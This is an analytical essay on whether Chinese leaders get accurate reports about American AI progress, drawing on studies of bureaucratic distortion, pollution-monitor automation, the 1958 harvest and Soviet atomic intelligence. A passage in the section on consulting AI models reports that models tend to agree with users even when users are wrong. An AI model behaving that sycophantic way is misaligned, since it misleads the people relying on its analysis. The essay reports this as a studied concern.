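A county official can hide a poor harvest because he controls the scales, but an official who plays down a rival's public progress risks being caught. If a vice minister reports that American models can do little more than summarise meetings, his superior can ask a relative who writes software.

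Rulers also know that officials mislead them, and China's rulers have spent decades building other sources of information. A warning inside one ministry has to get past every reviewer, but when there are several separate channels, only one has to pass it on. If each of five channels independently had a 60% chance of suppressing awkward news, all five would suppress it only about 8% of the time (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08). But if all five base their decisions on the same speech by Xi, they may well all suppress it.

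### Ways round the officials

Internal reference reports are one of the oldest of these channels. According to AP, newspapers, think tanks and universities across China file secret bulletins to local and provincial officials, while a few outlets, including the Xinhua news agency and the *People's Daily*, write directly for the country's rulers. A Xinhua reporter does not work for the mayor she writes about, so she can report what he would rather hide. When the coronavirus appeared in Wuhan, the Xinhua reporter Liao Jun assured the public that it did not spread from person to person, but in a confidential report she warned senior officials about a mysterious and dangerous disease.

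Officials have tried hard to block such reports. In Shanxi province, they gave reporters cash and gold ingots to cover up a mine accident that killed 38 people. Liao's public story about the police action against eight supposed rumourmongers also made the channel less useful, because it discouraged others from speaking up.

The example most relevant to American AI comes from foreign policy. In March 2022 Hu Wei, a government adviser, wrote an essay arguing that Beijing should side with Europe on Russia's invasion of Ukraine. According to Zhao Tong of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, Hu published it online because he doubted that his bosses would approve it as an internal report. Censors blocked it within hours, but more than 100,000 people had already read it. But Hu was disputing a policy that Xi had publicly endorsed, so an analyst reporting a new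 American model's test scores would usually run less risk. He would be closer to Hu's position if he argued that China's whole AI strategy was aimed at the wrong goal.

The political scientist Martin Dimitrov is more optimistic about such systems. His book *Dictatorship and Information* (2023) draws on party and secret-police archives from Bulgaria and comparable Chinese material. He told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2023) that communist states can solve the dictator's dilemma if they invest enough in collecting information. He stresses citizens' complaints, along with informants and internal journalism. People who ask for unpaid wages or a flat have no reason to fake contentment, so their complaints give the state a reliable measure of discontent. When complaints fell in Eastern Europe, officials correctly took this as a bad sign, because people had stopped expecting the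 state to help.

Dimitrov argues that Bulgaria's leaders foresaw the events of 1989 but lacked the money to buy off discontent and the means to repress it. Todor Zhivkov, who had ruled for 35 years, even knew that members of his Politburo were plotting against him. Matovski (2024) recounts in a review of *Dictatorship and Information* that reading the security services' reports on public anger had emboldened the plotters, so accurate reporting helped to remove Zhivkov from power.

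This evidence shows that a communist state can learn awkward facts about its own people, a stronger result than Wintrobe's theory would suggest. The finding doesn't carry over neatly to a rival's technology. The nearest equivalent to a citizen's complaint might be a Chinese laboratory's request for more chips. The laboratory would have good reason to describe its own shortages accurately, but leaders would learn little from it about American progress.

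Figures on a local government's achievements normally pass up the hierarchy one level at a time, and officials at each level can inflate them. Leaders who need accurate figures can also obtain the raw data directly, and Gao's *Bypass the Lying Mouths* (2016) calls such methods "bypassing strategies". Li Keqiang, later China's premier, did something similar when he ran Liaoning province. According to a leaked American cable, he told the US ambassador in 2007 that he judged the economy by electricity use, rail freight and bank lending.

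The Party also sends inspection teams from Beijing, which spend weeks in a province or ministry, interview officials individually and accept complaints. Such a team can't inspect a laboratory in San Francisco, but it could compare what a ministry's analysts wrote about American AI with what the ministry sent upward. An official who softened a warning would then have to worry that the team might find the earlier draft.

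### Automated pollution monitors

China's air pollution monitoring provides unusually good evidence of what happens when a government bypasses its officials. Cities' environmental bureaus used to collect their own readings and send them to the central government, which did not validate them. Local leaders' careers depended partly on the results, and a bureau could omit the dirtiest hours or write down a lower number. From about 2012 the government connected the monitoring stations to a network that sent readings to Beijing in real time and flagged stations whose readings differed from those nearby.

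Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, used this change to estimate how much the cities had been hiding. They compared readings from 654 stations in 123 cities just before and just after each city automated its monitoring. They looked at PM10, particles up to ten micrometres across, because the equipment and method for measuring it stayed the same. If the air itself had not changed overnight, a sudden jump in the readings would mean the earlier ones were too low.

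Reported PM10 jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre when monitoring was automated, and averaged 99.5 afterwards. The cities had been reporting about 65 when the true level was about 100. NASA satellite measurements of haze showed no jump. Of the 74 cities the researchers could estimate separately, 33 had clearly underreported. Poorer and more polluted cities tended to underreport more. The final version of the study put the average at about 28 micrograms, or 30%, according to the American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022).

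Some cities may have chosen when to automate, since half of those in the first wave did so before their deadline. A city that had been hiding pollution could have switched as the air was getting cleaner for the season. That would make the estimate too low, so it doesn't weaken the main finding.

Local governments soon looked for ways to manipulate the monitors. Officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton into the samplers, and others sprayed water near the sensors. So in 2016 Beijing handed the stations to six private firms, which it chose and paid itself. Fisman, Wang and Ye found in *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026) that cities then began giving other contracts to the firms that monitored them. The chance of such a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points from a base of 12.5%. After a city signed one, its stations reported cleaner air, but satellite data showed no change. Only cities whose leaders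 were young enough to be promoted increased these contracts. By a rough calculation, the collusion undid 65% to 130% of the improvement from the 2016 reform in the affected cities.

The collusion is harder to prove than the earlier underreporting. Lin Yang (2026), in *Discussion of "Strategic Capture of Monitors"*, points out that the satellite data cover squares about ten kilometres wide. If a city moved its pollution a few kilometres away from a station, the station would correctly record cleaner air, but the satellite data would show no difference. Cities do clean up selectively. *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found 3.2% less pollution next to automated monitors than farther away. Outright tampering also continued. In the city of Linfen, officials and staff of a monitoring firm lowered the readings by 30% to 50%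 by blocking air inlets and turning electric fans on the sensors, and police detained 16 people.

Automating the air pollution stations helped because local officials no longer handled the numbers that Beijing used to judge them. Local officials mostly never handled the numbers on American AI. The monitor at the US Embassy in Beijing is a closer parallel than the Chinese stations. It began publishing hourly pollution readings in 2008, which were typically higher than the official figures, and people began to doubt the official ones. Test scores for American models are also foreign measurements that anyone can look up and that Chinese ministries can't tamper with.

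A ministry could still choose which scores to send upward. If it commissioned an institute to test American models, the institute might hope for further contracts, as the six monitoring firms did. Progress toward AGI is also much harder to measure than pollution. It has no agreed unit, and two honest experts can look at the same test scores and disagree about whether AGI is two years away or twenty.

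### Reading what foreigners publish

In 2021 CSET estimated that some 100,000 collectors, analysts and field operatives worked in China's science and technology intelligence system, which follows foreign science. The system is based on statutes dating back to 1958 and supported China's development of nuclear weapons. American agencies tend to treat published material as a supplement to secrets, while their Chinese counterparts turn to it first. Hannas and Chang (2019) describe a service that monitors scientific literature around the clock, alongside students abroad, foreign experts and technology offices within ministries.

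These institutes should be able to follow American AI because they have specialists who can read technical papers. CSET also found that China's top leaders give the system great personal attention and rely on it for national decisions.

Most of this evidence concerns the system's size and uses, not how often its judgments were right. CSET was also urging Washington to create a centre of its own, so it had some reason to present the Chinese system as formidable. Much of the institutes' work has been finding foreign technology worth copying, which is a different skill from predicting where that technology will lead. Soviet analysts, for example, had read plenty of American documents and still decided that the Space Shuttle was a bomber.

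Later research suggests that the collecting has continued, at least in the military. *Private Eyes* (Haver, 2023), a study for the security company Recorded Future, describes a growing network of private firms, state companies, research organisations and universities that help the People's Liberation Army (PLA) exploit public information. But the volume has become a problem. In November 2023 researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Science wrote that traditional methods could no longer identify threats and opportunities promptly and accurately. They were arguing for AI tools and may have overstated the problem, but a reader could easily fall behind on American AI research.

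### Soviet spies and the atomic bomb

Stalin's government received accurate news of a rival's technology under much worse conditions than Xi's government is likely to face. In September 1941, with German armies advancing on Moscow, the Soviet intelligence station in London reported that Britain was studying a uranium bomb and that one might be ready within two years. By March 1942, officials under Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, had drafted a memorandum for Stalin recommending that trusted scientists see the intelligence.

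Georgy Flyorov, a young physicist, reached a similar conclusion without secret intelligence. He noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin that the silence meant the work had become secret. A Chinese institute that reads American AI papers could learn in the same way from a well-known group that suddenly stopped publishing, although companies also keep quiet for commercial reasons.

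Beria distrusted his own spies' reports. Anatoly Yatskov, an intelligence officer who worked in New York, later recalled that Beria suspected the West of planting them to lure the Soviet Union into wasting money. Beria reportedly threatened to put the officers in the cellar if the reports proved to be disinformation. The reports kept coming, though one might expect such threats to stop them or make them much vaguer.

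Early in 1943 the government showed the British material to Igor Kurchatov, the physicist it had chosen to lead Soviet nuclear research. Kurchatov considered in writing whether someone had invented it to mislead Soviet scientists. He lacked the equipment to repeat many of the experiments, so he checked whether the reasoning held together and agreed with what he knew. He doubted some of the conclusions, but he blamed those on the British scientists and judged the reports genuine. He then gave the intelligence service a list of questions to pursue. By the summer of 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had given the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb.

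The project nonetheless stayed small. Kurchatov's laboratory had fewer than a hundred staff in the spring of 1944, when the American project employed more than 100,000 people. That September he complained to Beria that the work abroad was on an unprecedented scale and that the Soviet effort was unsatisfactory. The bomb became a top priority only after the United States destroyed Hiroshima. Two weeks later, on 20 August 1945, Stalin put a special committee under Beria in charge of the project. The first Soviet bomb, which exploded in August 1949, closely followed the American design.

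In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway argues that Soviet leaders did not grasp the bomb's strategic importance until Hiroshima, even though they knew a good deal about how the Americans were building it. Scarcity also explains part of the delay in the Soviet bomb program. The Soviet Union was fighting for survival and had very little uranium until it seized German stocks in 1945, so even a leader who believed everything his spies reported might have put tanks first.

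The episode is the best historical evidence that an accurate account of a rival's technology can reach leaders through a frightened bureaucracy. It did so because the spies had documents and the government had a physicist who could judge them. Velikhov's scientists later gave Soviet leaders similarly sound advice on Star Wars. China has many people who could judge an American AI paper. But Hiroshima immediately settled any doubt about the bomb, and there may be no equivalent event to settle doubts about AGI while a rival still has time to respond.

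### Asking an AI model

Xi or his staff could also put their questions to an AI model. A model could read thousands of American papers overnight and summarise them without the draft passing through many officials who might change it to protect their careers. If this worked well, it would let Xi bypass the hierarchy more completely than any ruler has before.

Farrell, Newman and Wallace argued in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI is more likely to reinforce an autocrat's illusions. A model trained on censored writing learns a censored picture of the world, and a ruler who relies on it gets his own propaganda back as apparently neutral analysis. Democracies build biased systems too, but the people they harm can protest and sometimes get them corrected. In an authoritarian state, much of the bias may stay hidden from leaders.

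Their argument was mainly about how rulers learn about their own societies, where censorship does the most damage. It applies less well to American AI. Censors have much less reason to remove a paper on training methods than a post about a protest, and Chinese engineers discuss American models in detail. A Chinese model might therefore report American models' test scores accurately and still give a slanted answer about what AGI would do to the Party's power.

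Some evidence since 2022 supports the concern. *The Party's AI* (2025), by the Australian think tank ASPI, reports that the Party now uses language models to automate censorship, which could further reduce the candid Chinese writing available to train later models. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* (June 2025) found that the PLA had very likely adapted Chinese and foreign models for intelligence work and had probably bought AI tools for following foreign science. It warned that models built to conform to Party ideology could make the analysis less objective. Researchers at a Chinese police university had the opposite fear, writing in 2024 that careless use of ChatGPT could bring "Western capitalist values" into intelligence work.

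If officials act on that fear, they will lose something that might make AI useful to them, a source that did not learn from the Party's own writings. Chinese systems are still far from fully separate from American ones. PLA researchers built one intelligence model on Meta's Llama, and an entry in the OECD's *China Uses US AI Models to Enhance Military Capabilities* (2026) describes military researchers training systems on the outputs of American models. Systems built in these ways may carry over some American assumptions about AI, including the companies' confidence in their own progress.

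A model can also mislead a leader without any censorship. *PLA Daily*, the military's newspaper, has warned that models tend to agree with their users even when the users are plainly wrong, and that this could distort intelligence assessments and command decisions (reported by Liu in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*). The cause resembles Prendergast's explanation of yes-men. If people rate a model's answers during training and prefer those that match their own opinions, the model learns to give such answers, even though it has no career to protect.

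The newspaper's warning also slightly supports the optimistic view, since the Chinese military is at least discussing the fault in public. PLA researchers have also written that current models invent too many facts to be used directly in open-source intelligence, and have recommended keeping people in the process and tracing each claim to its source. Dimitrov found a similar limit in China's domestic surveillance, where police still need human informants to interpret what cameras and software collect.

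There is no public evidence that China's top leaders consult AI models about American progress, and Recorded Future considers it unclear how extensively even the PLA will use them for intelligence. A leader who did consult one could ask the same question twice, once as someone convinced that AGI is near and once as someone who thinks it is hype, and see whether the answer changed. That test would be awkward to try on a minister. In practice, though, an aide would probably choose the model, type the question and condense the reply, and would have the same reasons as other subordinates to be careful about what the leader hears.

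## Whether officials distort reports for which they cannot be blamed

The four views disagree first about what officials have to fear when they report on a foreign country. If officials shade reports mainly to escape blame, the reports Xi gets about American AI should be much more accurate than those about a bad harvest, because nobody in Beijing built the American models. If officials also shade reports to please their superiors, the reports about American AI might not be much more accurate.

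### What one prefecture left out

In December 2014 someone leaked the emails of a prefecture's propaganda department in south-central China. A prefecture is the level of government between a province and a county. Part of the department's job was to watch for angry complaints online and report them to the province. Pan and Chen (2018), in *Concealing Corruption*, used the leak to compare what the department knew with what it passed on, which researchers can very rarely do.

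The emails included 643 monitoring reports, which listed 3,423 complaints from 2012 to 2014. Pan and Chen focused on January to November 2014, when the archive was fullest, and had 1,412 complaints left after removing duplicates. The department sent some of its reports to the province and kept others inside the prefecture. The reports sent to the province contained 590 of the 1,412 complaints, or 42%.

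Complaints of official wrongdoing, such as embezzlement, illegal land seizures and violence, fared very differently depending on whom they accused.

| Whom the complaint accused | Complaints | Passed to the province | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prefecture's own government | 78 | 17 | 22% |
| A county with ties to the prefecture's leaders | 187 | 71 | 38% |
| Any other county | 136 | 68 | 50% |

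Of the 78 complaints that accused the prefecture, 17 (22%) were passed up, compared with 43% of those that did not, so such an accusation roughly halved a complaint's chances. The article gives the first share as 31%, and Stanford News' *Stanford study offers a glimpse into shortcomings in China’s anti-corruption drive* repeated that figure, but the article's own regression also gives 22%.

A county counted as tied if at least two members of the prefecture's ruling committee came from it or had worked there. The effect of these ties is less certain than that of accusing the prefecture itself. After Pan and Chen allowed for other differences between the complaints, a gap as large as the one between tied and untied counties would occur by chance nearly one time in ten. They also considered whether the department was holding back hearsay or matters that the province had no power to settle, but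 neither explained the pattern.

The department hid complaints mainly by leaving them out of its reports. The prefecture could delete posts only from websites it ran, which carried 16% of the complaints. Most of the others stayed on national sites, where provincial officials could have read them. The department omitted them anyway, presumably because it didn't expect anyone to check. Omission is a fairly safe way to mislead a superior, because every item on a partial list can be true. Pan told Stanford News that someone still writes the summary, however good computers become at searching online posts.

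This is a problem for the view that Xi would hear roughly the truth because American AI is so public. Public information deters an official from distorting a report only if his superior is likely to compare the two. A new American model attracts far more attention than a land dispute in a Chinese county, so someone near Xi would probably notice if a report left it out. He would be less likely to notice if the report left out a technical paper showing that the model had begun to improve its own training.

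Other things besides blame affected which complaints reached the province. Complaints that affected a group of people were 46 percentage points less likely to reach it than complaints about one person or household. The mildest complaints were 51 points more likely to reach it than the harshest, whoever they accused. Pan and Chen measured harshness with software trained on film reviews, so that figure is rough, but it suggests that officials may soften alarming news even when it does them no harm. Half of the complaints about counties with no known ties to the prefecture's leaders also never reached the province.

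All of this evidence comes from one prefecture. Pan and Chen can't prove that the emails are genuine, although the archive's size and complexity make forgery very unlikely. They also had no record of phone calls, meetings or other agencies' reports, so the province may have known more than the emails suggest. The prefecture's leaders had more to gain from promotion than the provincial leaders above them, which should have made them more eager to hide bad news than their superiors were to find it. But this imbalance was common, occurring in 45 of 54 randomly sampled prefectures.

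The department also depended on the people it monitored, because the prefecture's leaders decided whether to promote its head. State security is one of the few systems in which local offices answer first to their superiors within the system, so an intelligence officer has less reason to protect the officials around him, though he may still want to protect his own agency.

Local newspapers show a similar pattern. *Intergovernmental Conflict and Censorship* (Zhuang, 2022) found that during Xi's anti-corruption campaign, they underreported scandals about senior officials from their own province, even though those scandals interested readers more. They underreported more when the official was well connected. Newspapers write for the public, so this is weaker evidence about upward reporting, but it too suggests that officials report other people's bad news more readily than their own. If so, bad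 news about an American laboratory should be among the easiest to pass on.

### The harvest of 1958

Officials can also invent good news, as they did on an enormous scale during the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign of rapid industrialisation and collective farming, which began in 1958. That June, village officials in Henan province claimed a record wheat harvest of about 15 tonnes per hectare. By late September, Qinghai province claimed more than four times as much. Guangdong claimed a rice harvest of about 450 tonnes per hectare. People called these records "sputniks", after the Soviet satellite.

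*Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) lists 22 provinces that exaggerated their total grain output for 1958. Jilin exaggerated the least, by 13%, while Shandong exaggerated by 308%. Leaders in Beijing knew that the reports were inflated and tried to correct them. In November, Tan Zhenlin, the vice premier in charge of agriculture, lowered the figures and told Mao that the harvest was 425 million tons, or 375 million at the very worst. The actual harvest was about 200 million tons.

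Tan's estimate is a clear example of leaders discounting their reports too little. Mao thought China had more grain than it could use and proposed planting less. In 1959 the area sown with grain fell by about a tenth. Output fell by 15% that year, but China exported 4.16 million tons of grain, more than in any other year of the 1950s or 1960s. The famine of 1959 to 1961 killed an estimated 16 to 30 million people.

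Fan and colleagues compared two decisions about grain and conclude that provincial officials knew about the famine but Beijing didn't. Beijing decided how much grain each province had to send elsewhere, and provincial officials decided how much of the grain they had collected to sell back to hungry villages. By 1959, officials in provinces with a worse famine were selling back more, so they evidently knew that people were starving. Beijing's transfers did not begin to favour the worst-hit provinces until 1961.

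Beijing might instead have known about the famine and put the cities first. Fan and colleagues think this is unlikely because Mao reversed most of the policies in 1961, after asking colleagues to tour the country and sending his bodyguards to look at their own home villages. But when a few officials reported shortages in 1959, Beijing told them to find their own solutions, and months later they reported that all was well. The provinces probably hid how bad the famine was, and Beijing doesn't seem to have tried hard to find out.

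Accurate figures may have existed all along. Xue Muqiao, a former head of the national statistics bureau, recalled advising provincial statisticians to report whatever farm figures would please their provincial leaders, but to keep the real ones in case Beijing asked for them. A Chinese ministry could similarly keep an accurate assessment of American AI for itself and send the country's leaders a different one.

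Officials who reported false harvests were describing their own work. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, had no responsibility for grain, but Mao purged him after he wrote Mao a long letter criticising the Great Leap and the false reports. Frightened local officials went on reporting high yields. Someone with no share in a failure can therefore still suffer for describing it, if his description implies that the leader's policy is wrong. A report that an American company is close to AGI could imply the same about Xi's policy, whoever wrote it, because his government has put so much effort into spreading practical AI through industry.

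Researchers have also tried to measure how far ambition drove officials during the Great Leap. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) reported that provinces took more grain from peasants if their leaders were only alternate members of the Party's Central Committee and still hoped to become full members. However, the journal that published it, *American Political Science Review*, warned in an *Expression of Concern* (2023) that possible errors made the core findings unreliable and that the original data were no longer available. *The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung, 2014) used a different method and again found that career incentives mattered. Both studies measure grain taken, not false reports, so neither shows directly that ambitious officials lied more.

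### Growth figures today

Officials still inflate the numbers they report, but they exaggerate them much less. Luis Martínez compared countries' official growth figures with satellite measurements of their lights at night, which brighten as an economy grows and can't easily be faked by governments. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), he estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%. The Becker Friedman Institute's summary, which describes data from 184 countries between 1992 and 2013, gives the example of true growth of 2% reported as 2.7%. The overstatement was greater where a government had more reason to exaggerate or faced fewer checks. Growth is also overstated in democracies, where Ho Fai Chan and his co-authors found that overstatement tended to come before a rise in support for the party in power.

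National growth figures are a poor test of what a leader knows, because he may have ordered any exaggeration himself. The figures that Chinese provinces sent to Beijing in the 2000s and 2010s are a better test, because Beijing used them to judge the officials who sent them.

*A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) shows that the provinces' combined reported output was 4% to 6% below the national total in the mid-1990s and about 5% above it in the decade after 2006. Local governments paid the local statisticians and decided on their promotions. The National Bureau of Statistics in Beijing knew this, so it used tax records, economic censuses and other data of its own to mark the local numbers down.

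To check whether the bureau reduced local growth figures enough, Chen and colleagues used value-added tax receipts. Local governments have little reason to exaggerate these, because they must hand most of the money to Beijing. The bureau's corrections were about right until 2007 or 2008. After that, local exaggeration grew but the correction stayed the same, and official figures overstated growth by about 1.8 percentage points a year from 2010 to 2016. A leader who learned years ago how much his science ministry exaggerates could make the same mistake if he kept applying the old correction after the ministry's incentives had changed.

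The economist David Dollar, in a comment published with the article, thought the true error was smaller. Changes to tax exemptions could have distorted the receipts during the financial crisis. Chen and colleagues also made a second estimate from evidence such as electricity use, rail freight and trade, and in one version the overstatement was only 0.6 points a year. Both methods give about one point a year from 2012 to 2016. Dollar also noted that four large coastal provinces, including Guangdong, had fairly good data, and that ten provinces in the north-east and the interior accounted for much of the exaggeration.

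More recent estimates of China's growth vary widely. China reported growth of 5.0% for 2025, in line with its target of about 5%. Bank of Finland researchers put the true figure about one percentage point lower, according to Econbrowser's *Official GDP vs. Alternatives* (2026). The consultancy Rhodium Group is more sceptical, arguing in *China's Economy* that the economy shrank in 2022, when the official figure was 3% growth.

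If the moderate estimates are right, Chinese leaders now get a tolerably accurate picture of growth, even though thousands of officials have reason to inflate it. In 1958 the leadership's corrected estimate was about twice the true harvest, while half a century later the corrected growth rate was off by perhaps a percentage point a year. Wei Xiong, who worked on the famine study and commented on the GDP paper, doesn't expect another breakdown like the one during the famine, because Beijing has many other sources of information. This supports the view that leaders would hear roughly the truth about American AI, since their other sources on it are even better.

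Xiong also points out that exaggeration costs a province money. Suppose a province produces 100 billion yuan, collects 20% of that in tax and owes Beijing 10% of whatever output it reports. If it reports the true figure, it keeps 10 billion yuan. If it reports 110 billion, it owes 11 billion and keeps only 9 billion. Some fast-growing provinces may even underreport, to save on transfers and keep something in reserve for a bad year. An official who exaggerates or plays down an American laboratory's progress owes no such payment, so he has less reason to report accurately.

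Xiong thought the bureau that corrected the figures might itself be reluctant to publish growth far below the target that the government had already announced. The bureau also didn't say publicly how much each province exaggerated, possibly because some provincial leaders already sat on the Politburo and others would later join it. Whoever checks the ministries' reports on American AI may be similarly reluctant to contradict Xi if he has recently said that China is catching up.

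Officials sometimes have reason to admit that earlier figures were false. Officials in Liaoning, Tianjin and Inner Mongolia did so, typically after earlier leaders had been brought down by corruption charges. The new leaders could blame their predecessors and ask Beijing for more money, and may have exaggerated the earlier fraud to strengthen their case. A new science minister could have similar reasons to reveal, and perhaps exaggerate, how far China had fallen behind in AI. Xi might then hear that the United States had suddenly pulled ahead, even if it had made no unusual progress that year.

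### A report on the gap

Leaders will nearly always want American AI compared with Chinese AI, and the evidence on complaints, harvests and growth figures applies to the Chinese half of that comparison.

Suppose the best American model is twelve months ahead of the best Chinese one. A ministry describes the American model accurately but judges the Chinese one by its most flattering test results, which make it seem six months more advanced than it is, so the minister hears that the gap is six months. If he has used Chinese models and thinks they are far from AGI, he will conclude that the Americans are only six months further along, and will underestimate them. If he believes the flattering account of the Chinese model, he may judge the Americans correctly but overestimate China. Either way, he could be badly wrong about the race even though nobody has told him anything false about the United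 States.

The table below lists what the main Chinese bodies probably have to gain or lose. All of it is inference from what each body does, because no study has examined what they report about American AI.

| Body | Blame for a missed threat | Blame for falling behind | Gain from a larger gap | Gain from a smaller gap | Probable slant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence services | High | Low | More staff and attention | Little | Overstate the American lead |
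| Military | High | Moderate, for its own systems | Money for new weapons | Evidence that modernisation is working | Overstate the threat, hide its own weaknesses |
| Science ministry | Moderate | High | Research funds | A defence of past spending | Either way |
| Industry ministry | Low | High | Subsidies for chips and data centres | Evidence that its plans are working | Understate, unless it has an excuse |
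| AI companies | Low | Moderate | Chips and state support | Customers, investors and prestige | Depends on the audience |
| Propaganda bodies | Low | Low | Little | A story of national success | Understate |

Chinese officials may be blamed less for falling behind than the table suggests, because the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China. A ministry can report a wide gap and attribute it to Washington, whereas an official accused of stealing land has nobody else to blame. The science and industry ministries might therefore report American progress quite freely, and might even exaggerate it to win money for Chinese chips, much as Soviet weapons designers used American programmes to promote their own. The ministries would have more trouble explaining an American lead that came from better ideas.

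Ties between officials could matter as much as an agency's formal duties. The prefecture seems to have protected counties that its leaders knew well. A ministry that has funded a laboratory, or whose former staff now run it, might similarly avoid reporting that the laboratory's models are disappointing. It would have no reason to protect a laboratory belonging to a rival ministry or a distant province.

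AI companies could describe their gap with American rivals differently to different audiences. A founder might tell investors that his model matches the best American one, then tell a ministry that he will fall hopelessly behind without more chips. He may half believe both claims. The ministry can read his announcements to investors, so it will probably discount his appeal, though it may not know which claim is the distorted one.

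Propaganda bodies don't have to estimate when the United States will reach AGI, but they influence what other officials think it is safe to write. Rhodium Group's *The Strategic Logic of China's Economic Data* argues that growth figures help Beijing persuade foreigners that China's rise is unstoppable, while growth targets show lower officials what to aim for. Claims that Chinese AI is catching up could also persuade foreigners and guide lower officials. Xinhua could publish such claims while telling senior officials something else, as its reporter in Wuhan did during the COVID-19 outbreak.

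The bodies in the table have reasons to slant their reports in different directions, which helps a leader who hears from several of them. If the intelligence services say that the Americans are two years ahead and the industry ministry says six months, he at least learns that one of them is wrong. The province in Pan and Chen's study had other ways to learn about the prefecture, but for online complaints it relied mainly on one department, whose chief answered to the people the department was supposed to watch.

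It's harder to find someone who is both expert and disinterested. The Chinese engineers who understand American models best mostly work for companies and laboratories building rival models, and the officials who follow the subject most closely tend to be those responsible for catching up. A diplomat or a clerk in the General Office has little to lose if China is far behind, but may not be able to tell whether a new model is a small or large improvement. Xi could ask an outsider to judge between the experts, as the Soviet government asked Kurchatov to judge its atomic intelligence. But Kurchatov read that intelligence before he had done any work that it could discredit, and the leading Chinese AI scientists have been building models for years.

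## Whether the type of regime or the design of its institutions matters more

A leader who can't find an expert without a stake in the answer can still make those who have one argue in front of him. China's industry ministry would find it harder to leave an embarrassing American model out of its report if an intelligence officer in the same meeting had tested it. Whether such arguments happen depends on how the leader organises his agencies, and some dictators have done this better than some elected presidents. The more this organisation matters, the less we can infer about the reports Xi receives just from knowing that China is a dictatorship.

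### How agencies check one another

In *Bureaucracies at War* (2024), the political scientist Tyler Jost argues that leaders often start conflicts on assumptions that their own officials could have corrected. He blames the rules about who advises the leader and who sees whose reports. In integrated institutions, the foreign ministry, the military and the intelligence services all advise the leader and can challenge one another's information. In siloed institutions, they report to the leader but not to each other, so the leader gets many reports that no other agency has checked. In fragmented institutions, the leader largely shuts them out. Officials then have little reason to gather information, since nothing they learn will affect the leader's decision, and speaking frankly becomes riskier.

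Integrated institutions give a leader the best information, but they also produce well-informed officials who can leak, oppose his policies or overthrow him. According to the book's *Introduction*, leaders therefore tend to accept integration only when they don't see their officials as a threat. A leader who feels threatened by his officials is likely to choose fragmentation if his survival depends on problems at home. He is more likely to choose silos if he faces serious dangers abroad and needs advice. Rulers make a similar trade-off when they prefer loyal advisers to competent ones.

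Jost tested the theory on data covering 152 countries from 1946 to 2015. States with integrated institutions were significantly less likely than others to start an international crisis and then fail to achieve their main aims. Since the Second World War, states have fallen short of their main aims in more than half of the crises they started. Nearly two in five leaders changed their institutions enough to move from one type to another, and most of those did so years after taking office.

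Some dictatorships had integrated institutions and some democracies did not. Lyndon Johnson feared leaks and cared most about his domestic programme, so he moved the main American decisions on Vietnam into a small Tuesday lunch. War games had repeatedly predicted that escalation would not make North Vietnam stop supporting the insurgency in the South, but he escalated in 1965. Still, the type of regime affects the choice of institutions. In a 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *CCP Wartime Decisionmaking*, Jost said that autocracy creates more opportunities for bad designs, partly because a democratic leader need not fear what will happen after he leaves office.

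The statistics can't fully separate cause from effect, because a leader who feels secure enough to let his agencies argue may also be more careful about starting crises. Mastro (2025), in *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, praises Jost for showing that institutional design predicts performance in crises better than regime type does. But she thinks he assumes officials have clearer information than they usually do. Officials can misread ambiguous evidence in good faith, and a leader can reject a good report because it doesn't fit his beliefs, as Stalin did in 1941. She also asks whether institutions affect long competitions as well as crises. The race toward AGI has so far been a long competition rather than a crisis, so Jost's results apply to it only indirectly.

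### China's crises under Mao and Deng

Comparing crises within one country helps separate the effect of institutions from that of regime type, because the regime stays the same while its institutions change. In *The Institutional Origins of Miscalculation in China’s International Crises* (2023), Jost examined China's security crises from 1949 to 2012 and concluded that the country's institutions help explain most of its miscalculations.

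In the spring of 1962, with the mainland weakened by famine, Chiang Kai-shek, the Nationalist leader on Taiwan, prepared to invade. Mao learned of this early through intelligence channels. He called several meetings, where diplomats and officers spoke fairly candidly even though he had already indicated that he took the threat seriously. The foreign minister, Chen Yi, suspected that Chiang was acting without American support. China mobilised troops openly and asked the Americans, through their ambassador in Warsaw, whether they were backing an invasion. President Kennedy personally approved the reply that they were not. The Chinese cable reporting it went to the senior Politburo members, the intelligence agency, the Foreign Ministry and the military leadership, so they all had the same evidence. Mao, who had used force in earlier crises over Taiwan, did not do so this time.

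Mao got good information about Chiang's plans to invade, although four years earlier officials had led him to believe that the harvest was about twice its real size. Jost would credit the foreign policy institutions, which he considers fairly integrated until about 1962. But fear of blame may also explain part of the difference, since nobody in the Foreign Ministry was responsible for Chiang's plans.

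Mao then took this system apart because he feared that the Party would lose its revolutionary zeal after his death. By March 1969, when Chinese troops ambushed Soviet ones on the disputed border, the Cultural Revolution had cut him off from most of his foreign policy officials. He expected a show of force to make Moscow back down, but the Soviet Union escalated. It opened another front in the west by August and was making veiled nuclear threats by autumn. Jost finds no sign in the available Soviet records that Moscow had been about to attack. Chinese diplomats had quietly doubted that the Soviet threat was so severe.

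Jost told ChinaTalk that officials in a fragmented system try to find out what the boss thinks and then look for evidence to support it. If they can't find out, they write something bland enough to be safe whatever happens. A leader could discount such reports, but Jost thinks people seldom discount enough when a report agrees with them. In 1969 this led Mao to overestimate the danger from a rival, so frightened officials don't always play rivals down.

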